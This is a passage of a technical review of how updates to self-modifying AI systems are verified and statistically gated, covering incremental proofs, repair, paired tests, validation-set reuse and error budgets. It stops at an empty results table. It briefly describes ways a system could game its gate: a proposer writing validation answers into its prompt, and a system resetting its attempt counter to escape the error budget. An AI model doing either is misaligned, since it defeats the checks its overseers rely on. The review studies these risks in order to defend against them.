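In a small example from the paper, a fresh proof takes nine bound calculations. Starting from the old tree's leaves reduces this to five, and first removing an unhelpful split reduces it to three. The candidate's proof is as sound as a fresh one because the old tree determines only which subproblems the verifier starts with, and the verifier calculates every bound anew. A misleading tree can therefore slow the verification but can't make the result wrong.

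Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on networks of 300 to 9,508 units after rounding the weights to 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. On image classifiers, it was 1.9 to 4.4 times as fast as a fresh proof after 16-bit rounding, and 1.3 to 2.0 times as fast after 8-bit rounding. On the collision-avoidance networks, it was 9.5 times as fast after 16-bit rounding and 3.1 times as fast after 8-bit rounding. The largest gain on a single question cut the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, because the tree shrank from 345 nodes to 28.

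Larger changes remove the advantage. When Ugare and colleagues changed every weight at random by 2%, IVAN was still faster on all five image classifiers. At 5%, it took almost twice as long as a fresh proof on one of them, and at 10% it was slower on four. These tests were deliberately severe, since even a 2% change to every weight alters a network more than rounding or fine-tuning usually does, but a system that retrains itself extensively could make changes of that size.

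If only the last layer changes, a short calculation shows how far an old proof extends. Suppose a property requires some output to stay above zero, and the verifier has proved that the output is always at least 0.5. Suppose also that the list of numbers entering the last layer has length at most 10, where length is the square root of the sum of squares. If the change in the last layer's weights has length s, it can lower the output by at most 10s. The tree that proved the property for the incumbent therefore also proves it for every candidate with s up to 0.05. Ugare and colleagues prove a general version of this bound.

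*Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2023) takes a similar approach with an SMT solver, a program that combines logical case analysis with arithmetic. For each case that it rules out, the solver finds an equation that cannot hold within the known bounds. The paper's tool, DeepInc, rebuilds that equation with the candidate's weights and solves the case again only if the equation no longer leads to a contradiction. If the incumbent had a counterexample, DeepInc first looks for one in the same part of the candidate's tree.

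Yang and colleagues report that DeepInc was faster than proving the property from scratch in most cases, sometimes by several orders of magnitude when the property held both before and after the change. Whenever it was slower, they found evidence that the modification had fundamentally changed the network's behaviour, even though the weights had moved only a little. A small change in the weights therefore does not reliably show that an old proof will help. DeepInc also requires both networks to have the same structure, so it could not be used after a system added a layer to itself.

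Another method, by Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), reuses parts of a proof across approximate versions of one network. They report that it handles only certain properties, such as robustness to rotating an image or altering part of it, and that it works only with verifiers that may fail to reach an answer.

### Proofs that cover a range of weights

A verifier can also prove a property for many candidates in advance. In an interval network, each weight is a range, such as 1.9 to 2.1. The verifier calculates bounds that hold for every input in the region and every choice of weights within the ranges. For example, if x is between 0 and 1 and w is between 1.9 and 2.1, relu(wx) is at most 2.1. This proves that the output stays below 2.5 for every such w, so the system can change its weights within the ranges without a new proof.

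*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) applied this to a network that predicts a person's next movements from the previous ones and keeps learning while in use. The verifier had to show that the predicted speeds and accelerations always stayed within reasonable limits. Wei and Liu let each weight vary by five times the largest change seen in a single update.

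| Method | Average time per update | Share of the input region proved |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh proof | 11.55 seconds | 93.70% |
| Reusing the old splits | 3.90 seconds | 93.67% |
| Reusing the old splits, with an interval network | 0.43 seconds | 93.14% |

When updates changed only the last layer, the verifier could also keep its results for all the earlier layers, and the time fell from 11.4 seconds to 0.12. On an image classifier, where the bounds take more computation, the old splits and an interval network together reduced the time from 75 seconds to 8.

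Weights stay within wider ranges for longer, but wider ranges make the bounds looser. If a unit adds up 1,000 inputs of size 1, and each weight can move by plus or minus 0.001, the sum can move by plus or minus 1. Later layers may amplify this uncertainty. At some width, the verifier can no longer prove the property. Once the weights have left their ranges, the verifier has to build a new interval network around the current weights. The speed-up was therefore smaller when Wei and Liu made the updates larger.

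### Repairing a network

Provable repair starts with properties that the old network violates and calculates a change to its weights that guarantees the new network satisfies them. This is simplest if only the last layer changes. The outputs then depend linearly on the adjustable weights, and the inputs at which earlier units switch on or off stay the same, so a linear program can find the smallest change that makes every property hold.

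Take the network from the discussion of bounds, relu(x) − relu(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. Suppose a new rule says that the output must not exceed 0.9 when x is between 1 and 2. Write the repaired network as

a × relu(x) + b × relu(x − 1).

Both units are on between x = 1 and x = 2, so the output there is a straight line and satisfies the rule throughout the interval if it does at both ends. The rule requires a ≤ 0.9 at x = 1 and 2a + b ≤ 0.9 at x = 2. The smallest sufficient change lowers a from 1 to 0.9 and leaves b at −1.

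The repair guarantees that the rule holds for infinitely many inputs, but it also lowers the output at x = 0.5 from 0.5 to 0.45, where nobody wanted a change. At x = 2 the output falls to 0.8, which is lower than the rule required. The developer can add a second rule that the output at x = 0.5 must be at least 0.48, but this requires a ≥ 0.96, which contradicts a ≤ 0.9. No change to the last layer satisfies both rules, so the developer would have to change an earlier layer or add a unit.

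A large network may have thousands of properties that a repair could break. To reduce this risk, Yang and colleagues limit how much an existing repair method, ART, can change the weights, and they use DeepInc to check whether the repair fixed the violated property. In their experiments, the repaired networks kept more of their other properties, especially robustness around individual inputs, than networks repaired by earlier methods. Limiting the changes makes side effects less likely, but a developer who needs a guarantee that the other properties still hold has to prove each one again.

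### Protecting part of the input space

Equivalence over all inputs rules out the improvements that developers usually want. Two classifiers that always choose the same class have the same accuracy, and if two predictors always agree within ε, the candidate's average error can fall by no more than ε. Full equivalence is still a sensible standard when the goal is to improve something else, such as speed or memory use, but even then it may be too strict. Teuber and colleagues consider Top-1 equivalence typically impossible to prove over large parts of the input space because pruning always changes some behaviour.

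A candidate that is supposed to give better answers has to give some different ones. The developer can require agreement on a protected region and leave the candidate free elsewhere. The repair example allows this if the developer adds one unit:

relu(x) − relu(x − 1) − 0.2 × relu(x − 0.5).

The output is now 0.9 at x = 1 and 0.7 at x = 2, so the new rule holds. For x up to 0.5, the added unit is off, so the output is unchanged. To prove equivalence on this region, the verifier only has to show that the added unit stays off.

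Between 0.5 and 1 the new output gradually moves away from the old one. A ReLU network is continuous, so its output cannot jump, and there has to be some space between the inputs where the candidate must agree with the incumbent and those where it must differ. If a developer protects all the photographs that the incumbent labels correctly, and a mislabelled photograph is almost identical to one of them, a tight tolerance may make the mistake impossible to correct.

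The developer also has to define the protected region mathematically, choose what kind of agreement to prove, and decide how to handle the incumbent's known mistakes. The region can be a set of small boxes around stored images, but a new photograph will almost never fall inside one. If the developer knows the correct labels of the stored images, proving that the candidate classifies the boxes correctly is better than proving equivalence, which would preserve the incumbent's errors. Equivalence is more useful when the developer trusts the incumbent but has no labels.

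The confidence-based definition does not require a description of images, because the incumbent's confidence determines which inputs are protected. Suppose that the incumbent is at least 90% confident on 80% of tasks, and that it is right on 98% of those tasks and 60% of the others. Its accuracy is 90.4%. A candidate that provably keeps every confident answer must repeat the incumbent's confident mistakes, so its accuracy can be anywhere from 78.4%, if it gets every unprotected task wrong, to 98.4%, if it gets them all right. Only tests on the unprotected tasks can narrow this range.

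The protection can weaken over a series of updates. If each of ten candidates stays within 0.1 of its predecessor, the last one can differ from the original by almost 1. Under the confidence-based definition, a candidate can keep every protected answer but with lower confidence, which leaves fewer answers protected at the next update. A developer can prevent both problems by comparing every candidate with the original network, but the proofs will probably become harder as the weights move further from their original values.

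## Testing one candidate change on sampled tasks

A developer without proof that a candidate is better can run it and the current version on a random sample of tasks and check whether the candidate's lead is too large to be luck. The number of tasks needed depends on the size of the gain, how the developer compares the two versions, and whether earlier decisions used the same tasks.

### Counting only the disagreements

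In a paired comparison, both versions attempt the same tasks. Tasks that both solve or both fail provide no evidence about which version is better, so the test excludes them. A win is a task that only the candidate solves, and a loss is one that only the incumbent solves (a negative flip). If the two versions have the same population score, each disagreement is equally likely to be a win or a loss, like the toss of a fair coin.

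In the earlier example, the candidate had 35 wins and 15 losses on 1,000 tasks. If those tasks are a random sample from a larger distribution, luck is a poor explanation for the result, because 50 tosses of a fair coin produce 35 or more heads only about 0.3% of the time. If the same two-point gain had come from 100 wins and 80 losses, the probability would be about 8%, and a gate that allows a 5% chance of error would reject the candidate. This calculation is the exact form of a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947.

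Wu and colleagues used this test on two successive updates to an image classifier. For each update, they drew 25,000 images at random from a pool of about 50,000. The first candidate had 3,941 wins and 954 losses, so they adopted it. The second had scored 0.43 points above the incumbent on the images used to select it, but it had 401 wins and 405 losses on the new draw, so they rejected it. On 12,804 further images, the rejected candidate was only 0.04 points better than the incumbent. A fresh random draw keeps the test valid even if some images have appeared before, but the result applies only to accuracy on the pool.

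### The number of tasks for a one-point gain

Suppose a candidate's true gain is one percentage point. The developer wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a candidate with no gain, and an 80% chance (the power of the test) of accepting this one.

Score each task 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. If the versions disagree on a share q of tasks and the true gain is μ, the score has mean μ and variance q − μ². By a normal approximation, the required number of pairs is

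n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × (q − μ²)/μ²,

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve for 5% error and 80% power. With q = 0.10 and μ = 0.01, n is about 6,200. The developer would expect around 340 wins and 280 losses.

Pairing greatly reduces the number of tasks needed. If the incumbent solves 70% of tasks and the candidate 71%, detecting the difference with separate samples would take about 26,000 tasks for each version, because differences in difficulty between the samples would add noise. But small gains require many tasks even with pairing, since halving the gain quadruples the number of pairs needed. To detect a gain of 0.04 percentage points between versions that disagree as rarely as Wu and colleagues' second pair (3.2% of images), a developer would need more than a million pairs.

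Wu and colleagues also give a formula that does not rely on the normal approximation. With α as the permitted chance of a false acceptance and β as the permitted chance of missing the gain, it is enough to have slightly more than

n = (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))².

For α = 0.05, β = 0.20 and μ = 0.01, this is about 180,000 pairs, or 29 times as many. A factor of ten comes from using only the fact that each score lies between −1 and 1. The formula must therefore cover versions that disagree on every task, which would make the variance ten times larger. The remaining factor of about 2.9 comes from using Hoeffding's inequality, which is looser than the normal curve because it holds for every distribution in that range.

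The larger figure is enough, but it isn't necessary. When answers are either right or wrong, the exact test on wins and losses also keeps its 5% limit without any approximation, and it needs roughly the smaller number of pairs. But the developer must guess the rate of disagreement in advance. If the rate is 20% instead of 10%, the same test needs twice as many pairs.

### Using the same tasks again

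Few developers can collect thousands of new labelled tasks for every candidate, so they often score every candidate on the same validation set. Many self-modifying systems also use a greedy gate, which accepts any candidate that scores higher than the current system.

Picking the candidate with the highest score tends to overstate its gain. With 40 tasks and 10% disagreement between candidate and incumbent, the measured gain has a standard deviation of 5 points. If no candidate is better than the incumbent and their errors are independent, the best of four will look about 5 points better on average, and the best of 16 about 9 points better. A developer who chooses all the candidates before seeing any scores can correct for this bias by requiring a larger lead.

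That correction no longer works once the scores influence which candidates come next. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that a score on held-out data is a fair estimate because the predictor was chosen independently of those data. A candidate designed in response to earlier scores is no longer independent of the data.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that using scores to combine submissions can inflate the final score much more than picking the best submission does. In competitions like those on Kaggle, participants submit predicted labels and see a score. In the paper's attack, a participant submits random yes-or-no labels many times, keeps the submissions that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden labels and 400 submissions, the best single submission would score a little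 over 52%, but the majority vote would score about 57%. On new data, both would be right half the time. A self-modifying system that accumulates edits because each one raised the same validation score may unintentionally inflate that score in a similar way.

Recent experiments found a large bias of this kind. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for 20 rounds, with four proposals per round and a greedy gate. They then scored the final instructions on 600 tasks that the gate had never used. When the gate reused the same 16 tasks, the final validation score was 13 to 20 points too high, depending on the model and type of task. With 256 tasks, it was 1 to 5 points too high. In one setting, where a model sorted messages from bank customers, the score on 16 tasks rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on the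 600 unused tasks did not improve.

Reusing the validation set can also make a greedy gate stricter. If the incumbent's score on that set is partly luck, it is harder to beat there, so the gate may reject candidates that are actually better. Hu and Tang found patterns consistent with this effect, which they call lock-in, but could not establish how many real improvements were rejected because of it.

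### Revealing less about the scores

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what participants learn. It reveals a submission's score only if that score beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of one percentage point, the best score can improve only about 100 times, so the reported scores contain little information about the hidden labels. The proof counts every sequence of reported scores that a participant could receive, then applies the usual correction for multiple candidates to every classifier those sequences could lead to.

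For k submissions and n tasks, the Ladder's worst-case error is of order (log k/n)^(1/3). Under the attack, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows like √(k/n), which is far worse when k is large. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can achieve an error below the order of √(log k/n).

To keep the error within two points over 1,000 submissions, with 95% confidence and a one-point margin, their theorem requires about 6.6 million tasks. About 13,000 would be enough if the participant had chosen all 1,000 classifiers in advance. The gate also cannot detect gains smaller than the margin. If a participant uses several accounts, the number of tasks needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015). A system with several proposers would have the same problem if each received its own feedback.

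Ordinary reuse of a test set may cause much less overfitting than the worst case. When Blum and Hardt applied a version of the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition with 3,600 public test items, the ranking barely changed because little overfitting had occurred.

Thresholdout, the method of Dwork and colleagues, uses a training set that the proposer can examine freely and a second, hidden set. For each candidate, the algorithm compares the average scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training score, which the proposer already had. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It returns no more scores once the budget runs out.

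The number of hidden tasks required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but it also grows with the budget. The theorem's constants are so large that, for 1,000 candidates, an error of at most two points and 95% confidence, the simpler of its two bounds requires about 43 million hidden tasks per unit of budget. A smaller set may work in practice, but without this guarantee.

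A measure that takes less testing is to keep some tasks out of the process. Hu and Tang scored only the starting instruction and a late one on 64 tasks that the gate had never used. This removed the average bias from the reported gain, and the typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7 in the runs that selected on 16 tasks. This audit corrects the reported gain but does not improve the decisions that led to it. If a developer uses the audit results to guide further changes, the audit tasks become another validation set.

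### A test based on betting

The tests described so far fix the number of tasks in advance. A developer who checks the result after every task and stops as soon as it looks good has more than a 5% chance of a false acceptance, because every check is another opportunity for a lucky lead. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that stays valid no matter when the developer stops.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, June 2026) uses an e-process to decide whether a self-modifying agent should adopt a candidate change. The e-process tracks the wealth of an imaginary gambler, who starts with 1 and bets half of their current wealth on the candidate each time it and the current agent get different results on a task. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5, while a tie leaves it unchanged. The candidate is accepted as soon as the wealth reaches 20 and rejected if the tasks run out first.

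Eight straight wins are enough, since 1.5^8 is about 25.6. With one loss, the candidate needs ten wins, because nine would bring the wealth to only 19.2. On average, a loss takes about 1.7 wins to make up.

The limit of 5% on false acceptances follows from a short argument.

1. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each disagreement is a win with probability p of at most 1/2, whatever happened before. On average, the bet multiplies the wealth by 1.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + p, which is at most 1.
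2. The expected wealth therefore never rises above its starting value of 1. This remains true if the gate stops betting when the wealth reaches 20, because the wealth then stays where it is.
3. Let A be the probability that the wealth reaches 20 within some number of tasks. It ends at 20 or more in those cases and is never negative in the others, so the expected wealth is at least 20A.
4. Since the expected wealth is at most 1, A is at most 1/20, or 5%.

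The result does not depend on the number of tasks, so the limit holds however long the test continues. This is an instance of Ville's inequality: if a quantity starts at 1, is never negative and is never expected to rise, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

### Why the gate misses small gains

A candidate can be better than the incumbent and still lose the bet. Wealth changes by multiplication, so its typical path depends on the expected change in its logarithm:

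p × ln 1.5 + (1 − p) × ln 0.5.

This is zero when p = ln 2/ln 3, or about 63%. If the candidate wins a smaller share of disagreements, its wealth tends to shrink over time. For example, if it wins 55 out of 100 disagreements, its wealth ends at 1.5^55 × 0.5^45, or about 0.00014. When p is 55%, the expected wealth still grows by 5% with each bet, but only because a few extremely lucky runs raise the average.

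A candidate that gains one point and disagrees with the current system on 10% of tasks wins 55% of those disagreements. PACE would accept such a candidate at most 16% of the time, even with an unlimited supply of tasks. (The proof is the same as before, applied to the wealth raised to the power 0.62, whose expected value stays constant when p is 55%.) The ordinary paired test has an 80% chance of detecting the same gain with 6,200 tasks. With 10% disagreement, PACE's wealth tends to grow only if the true gain exceeds about 2.6 points.

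Smaller bets would help. If the gate bets 10% of its wealth each time, the break-even point falls to 52.5%, and a candidate that wins 55% of disagreements reaches 20 after about 600 of them on average, or roughly 6,000 tasks. But a clearly better candidate would then need 32 straight wins instead of eight. Wu and colleagues avoid choosing a single bet size by splitting the starting wealth equally among four sizes and adding up the results. The total is still a valid e-process, but if only one of the four grows, it has to reach 80 times its starting stake instead of 20.

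### How PACE performed

ZayxShawn tested the gate on very small language models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The weights stayed fixed while a separate language model proposed one edit to the system prompt in each round. The main tasks were school mathematics problems. The gate reused the same 40 tasks in every round, and ZayxShawn audited the accepted edits on another 120 that the gate never used. An acceptance counted as false if accuracy on the audit tasks did not rise.

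In the controlled experiment, the starting prompt included a harmful instruction. Removing it was a large, known improvement, and each run tested whether a gate would accept this edit and reject worthless ones. The stochastic experiment had no planted improvement, and the model chose its words partly at random, so its scores varied between runs. The controlled results are averages over five runs, and the stochastic results are averages over three.

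| Experiment | Model size | Gate | Edits accepted per run | Counted as false | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 1.5 billion | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | +57 |
| Controlled | 1.5 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | +57 |
| Controlled | 3 billion | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | +54 |
| Controlled | 3 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | +74 |
| Stochastic | 0.5 billion | Greedy | 20.7 | 82% | −5 |
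| Stochastic | 0.5 billion | PACE | 0.3 | 33% | 0 |
| Stochastic | 1.5 billion | Greedy | 15.3 | 72% | −3 |
| Stochastic | 1.5 billion | PACE | 0.3 | 33% | −1 |
| Stochastic | 3 billion | Greedy | 13.3 | 100% | 0 |
| Stochastic | 3 billion | PACE | 0.0 | 0% | 0 |

PACE found the planted improvement in every controlled run and accepted nothing else. It also used about 18% fewer evaluations than the greedy gate because it could stop early. Its 20-point advantage with the largest model is less certain, because the greedy gate's results varied widely and ZayxShawn considers the difference within the noise of five runs. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did just as well in the controlled experiment and also accepted fewer than one edit per run in the stochastic one. Most of the benefit therefore came from requiring strong evidence, which can be done without an e-process.

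These results are less informative than they look because the validation set has only 40 tasks. PACE can accept a candidate only when it has at least eight more wins than losses, which is a lead of 20 points on a set that size. The planted improvements were far larger than that. ZayxShawn used a milder instruction, whose removal was worth about 18 points. In that test, PACE gained 14 points on average and the greedy gate gained the full 18, although 17% of the greedy gate's acceptances were harmful. The stochastic experiment contained no large improvement, so a gate that rejected everything would have done as well as PACE.

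The percentages of false acceptances are also rough. An edit with a true gain of one point and 10% disagreement would fail to raise the score on 120 audit tasks about 42% of the time, and would then be counted as a false acceptance. The number of edits is firmer evidence against the greedy gate, which rewrote the prompt 13 to 21 times per run when there was little to gain. The pattern was the same on a second set of arithmetic problems and a set of science questions. All the experiments used one family of models and changed only prompts, so they do not show how the gate would handle new weights or code.

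### What the 5% limit covers

ZayxShawn states that the limit applies to each decision, not to the whole run. If a system proposes 100 candidates that are no better than the incumbent, a gate with this limit may accept up to five of them on average. Limiting the number of wrong acceptances over the whole run requires further rules.

The limit for a single decision also assumes that a worthless candidate wins at most half of its disagreements, and reusing tasks can break this assumption. Suppose a proposer has seen the 40 validation tasks and writes their answers into the prompt. The candidate will win every disagreement on those tasks, and PACE will accept it after eight, even though it is no better on any others. ZayxShawn treats the effect of reuse as an experimental question that the theorem does not resolve. Hu and Tang are stricter, pointing out that the guarantee holds only for one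 fixed candidate on fresh tasks, and that reusing the tasks or testing only the best of several candidates removes it.

Hu and Tang also found that a cautious gate can lose more by rejecting good changes than it saves by blocking bad ones. In their runs on sorting questions by type, a McNemar test with a 5% limit and 16 tasks left the two models 7.4 and 12.3 points behind the greedy gate. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction was usually a real improvement on these tasks, but the test rejected most of the improvements because 16 tasks provided too little evidence. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were improvements, depending on the setting, which makes caution more valuable. But none of the stricter gates they tried in the main study reliably beat the greedy gate over a whole run.

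## Limiting wrong acceptances over a long series of updates

Even with a 5% limit on the chance of a wrong acceptance in each decision, a gate that tests 100 worthless candidates can have a 99% chance of accepting at least one. If the gate allows small losses, those losses can also add up, even if every statistical test result is correct. Researchers who study drug trials call this gradual deterioration bio-creep.

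### Deterioration through tolerable updates

By 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved only "locked" medical software, which cannot change after approval. That year it proposed that a manufacturer could agree on an update procedure in advance and then follow it without a new review each time. The proposal did not specify the procedure. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) compares several. It assumes the manufacturer may propose any update, including harmful ones, because a firm can profit from changes that don't benefit patients, for example by extending a patent.

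Under their standard, a new model is an acceptable replacement for an old one if it is better on at least one measure and no more than a set margin worse on any other. For a diagnostic test, the measures are sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). The policies differ mainly in which old model they use for the comparison.

- Reset compares each new model only with the one now in use.
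- Baseline compares it only with the first approved model.
- BAC, short for bad approval count, compares it with every model approved so far. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals in any period of a set length.

In one simulation, the margin was 5 points. Each new model was 2.5 points worse than the last on either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each update. Every model met the standard when compared with its predecessor, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans, had 87% sensitivity and 89% specificity when the FDA approved it. After 20 such updates, a device that started at those values would have 74.5% sensitivity and 76.5% specificity.

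Reset let this happen consistently. A larger sample would not have helped, since each approval was correct by Reset's own standard. BAC prevented it because the second update was already worse than the original model on both measures.

Baseline fails in a different way, because it can approve a model that has lost most of the earlier gains but is still better than the first version. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 periods and then alternated between ten periods of decline and ten of improvement. Baseline performed much like a policy of approving everything.

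BAC tests a new model against each earlier one, from oldest to latest, and stops at the first failure. Each test can run at the full error level, because a bad model must pass the comparison it should fail to be approved. Feng and colleagues limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any 15 periods. Testing each proposal uses some of this allowance, which becomes available again once the test is more than 15 periods old. Over 150 periods, the policy could therefore make about two bad approvals on average. Extending the 15-period window indefinitely would limit the expected total to 0.2, but the allowance would never become available again, and later tests would become too strict to pass.

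A fourth policy, BABR, limits bad approvals relative to the number of benchmarks, which are approved models that have proved better than the previous benchmark. Each new benchmark makes later tests less strict. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks rather than approvals because a manufacturer could inflate the number of approvals by alternating between two models that are acceptable replacements for each other. In their simulations, BAC and BABR controlled bio-creep without losing much ability to approve good updates.

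These guarantees assume that patients and data stay the same. Feng and colleagues extend them to changing data, provided the same updates remain acceptable. The gate tests each period separately and combines the results, instead of pooling all the patients. If acceptability keeps changing, old data no longer help, and a bad approval is hard to define because a model that looks bad this month may look good the next. Feng and colleagues recommend checking whether acceptability is changing before using either policy.

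### An error budget for the whole run

In 2015, Philip Thomas and colleagues published high-confidence policy improvement, a method for repeated updates. It replaces a system's rule for choosing actions only if a confidence bound on the new rule's expected reward, estimated from records of past behaviour, exceeds a level that the user sets. Wu and colleagues point out that a guarantee for each use of such a method does not by itself cover the whole series.

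Their Statistical Gödel Machine, released in 2025 and revised in 2026, provides one. It limits the familywise error rate, the probability of at least one false acceptance (ties included) in the entire run. The developer sets a total error budget δ, such as 5%, and gives attempt k a part of it, α_k. One suitable schedule is

α_k = δ/[k(k + 1)].

Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first K parts add up to δ × [1 − 1/(K + 1)]. This total stays below the budget δ however long the run continues.

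1. The test at attempt k accepts a candidate that is no improvement with probability at most α_k, whatever happened in earlier attempts.
2. The probability that candidate k is no improvement and still passes is therefore at most α_k.
3. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. This is the union bound, and it holds even if the events influence one another.
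4. The sum of all the α_k is at most δ, so the probability of any false acceptance is too.

If the score and the distribution of tasks stay fixed, then with probability at least 1 − δ every accepted update is a real gain, so the population score never falls during the run and bio-creep cannot occur. But the theorem does not guarantee that the system will accept any updates, since a gate that rejected every candidate would satisfy it.

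Later attempts need stronger evidence. The table applies the single-test formula for a sufficient sample size to a true gain of five points, with an 80% chance of accepting the candidate and δ = 0.05.

| Attempt | Permitted error | Sufficient number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 8,100 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 13,100 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 18,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 23,100 |

The sample size for each attempt grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the permitted error. At attempt 100 the permitted error is about 5,000 times smaller than at attempt 1, but the sample is only 2.2 times larger. But if every attempt uses fresh tasks, the first hundred take about 1.6 million pairs in total, and detecting gains of one point would take 25 times as many. An exact test on wins and losses needs fewer pairs, though it also needs more as the permitted error shrinks.

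### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

The budget gives no protection if the system can change how the gate tracks it. A system that reset the count of attempts to 1 after each rejection could test every candidate at 2.5% forever. Wu and colleagues therefore place four things outside the part that may change: the evaluator, access to the test data, the code of the statistical test and the record of the budget. The gate has to reserve α_k before the test produces any results. That amount is not restored if the candidate fails or the test is interrupted, and a restart may not reset the count.

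This boundary is stricter than in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which may rewrite even its own proof searcher. In the statistical version, switching to a better evaluator requires a separate argument that the new tests are valid, and a certificate from the old evaluator is not sufficient. The theorem also assumes that the protected code works correctly.

### What the budget gained and cost

Wu and colleagues first tested the gate on a problem small enough that they could calculate every population score. A program estimated the area under each of 36 curves by dividing it into strips, and the system could change the number of strips. The score was the share of the 36 answers with an error of at most 0.001. They ran each gate 2,000 times, with 40 rounds per run.

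| Gate | Runs with a false acceptance | Average final score | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, with eight sampled tasks | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| 5% limit on each decision | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| 5% limit on the whole run | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Most of the benefit came from requiring evidence at all. The limit on the whole run required slightly more evaluations than the limit on each decision and prevented no additional errors. Three quarters of the greedy gate's runs included a harmful update, but later updates repaired most of the damage, and its final score was only two points lower. When Wu and colleagues required answers ten times as precise, the greedy gate made no false acceptances and reached the same final score as the two gates with a 5% limit, with less than 40% of the evaluations that either one used.

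A second set of simulations, with invented candidates of known quality, did show a difference between the two limits. Between 3.35% and 3.95% of runs had a false acceptance under the limit on each decision, against 0.15% to 0.20% under the limit on the whole run. But nearly all the false acceptances that the stricter limit prevented were of updates that changed nothing, and harmful updates were almost never accepted under either limit. In the settings where the largest available gain was 0.10, the stricter limit reduced the number of accepted improvements from about 1.3 per run to 0.3 and cut the total gain to a quarter.

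Some of that loss came from the test's bet size, which suited larger gains, but a better test could not have recovered all of it. At the tenth attempt, the gate had a 4.6% chance of accepting a candidate with a gain of 0.10. No test with the same permitted error and at most 512 observations could have had more than a 14.6% chance of accepting it.

The procedure worked on a real network in the image-classifier experiment, where the gate adopted one checkpoint and rejected the next. In each round, the system trained three versions of the incumbent at different learning rates and sent the best to the gate. The second round started from the weights adopted in the first. On images reserved for a final audit, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. Confirmation took about 30 seconds of computing per attempt, compared with four hours of training in total. However, two attempts are too few to show whether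 the budget for wrong acceptances holds over a long run, and an ordinary 5% test would have made the same two decisions.

In the revised paper, Wu and colleagues also no longer count some earlier reported improvements, on the CIFAR-10 image set and a simulated lunar lander, as certified. For CIFAR-10, 25 pairs of training runs had an average gain of 2.35 points, but the lower confidence bound in the original graphic was about −80 points.

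### Limiting the share of bad updates

A developer who expects many useful updates may prefer to tolerate a few bad ones. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, propose a gate called TRUST that limits the false evolution rate. Let R be the number of accepted updates in a run and F the number of those whose true loss is at least the noninferiority margin ε. The rate is

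E[F / max(R, 1)].

If a run accepts ten updates and two of them lose at least ε, its share of bad updates is 20%. The rate is the average of this share over all possible runs. A 30% limit on the rate allows several bad updates in a long run that also accepts many good ones. If every candidate is bad, accepting any of them makes the share 100%, so the same limit allows up to a 30% chance of accepting at least one.

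TRUST divides a budget q among the planned rounds, equally by default. The permitted error in a round is its share multiplied by one plus the number of updates accepted so far. With q = 30% and 30 rounds, each share is 1%, so the permitted error is 1% for the first test and 5% for a test after four acceptances.

The multiplication is safe because a bad update matters less once the run has accepted others. If the gate has already accepted four updates, accepting another makes at least five, so a bad one adds at most 1/5 to the final fraction of accepted updates that are bad. The gate accepts a bad update with probability at most 5%, so it adds at most 1% on average, which is its share of the budget. The shares add up to at most q, so the false evolution rate is also at most q.

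A language model may move budget between rounds after reading the proposed edit and the history of the run. It can waste budget on poor candidates, but it cannot use more than remains, so its mistakes do not affect the limit on wrong acceptances. In one comparison, the final score was 44.9% with these adjustments and 43.8% without them, a difference small enough to be chance with five runs per version.

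The test is an e-process, like the one in PACE, but it measures evidence against the claim that the candidate is worse by at least ε. A tie counts slightly in the candidate's favour, because a candidate that much worse should lose more often. With ε = 10 points and a permitted error of 1%, the test accepts a candidate after five wins and 35 ties. PACE ignores ties and needs eight wins, even with its permitted error of 5%.

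Gao and colleagues tested the gate on questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA), reading questions that require counting or arithmetic (DROP) and programming problems (APPS). Two language models with fixed weights, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, each worked on all three benchmarks. The system edited its harness for 30 rounds, and each round drew up to 40 tasks from a pool of 200. The table averages five runs of each of the six model-benchmark combinations. "Whole-run limit" is the better of two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine.

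| Gate | Final gain (points) | Accepted updates that did not improve | Improving candidates accepted | Largest fall during a run (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
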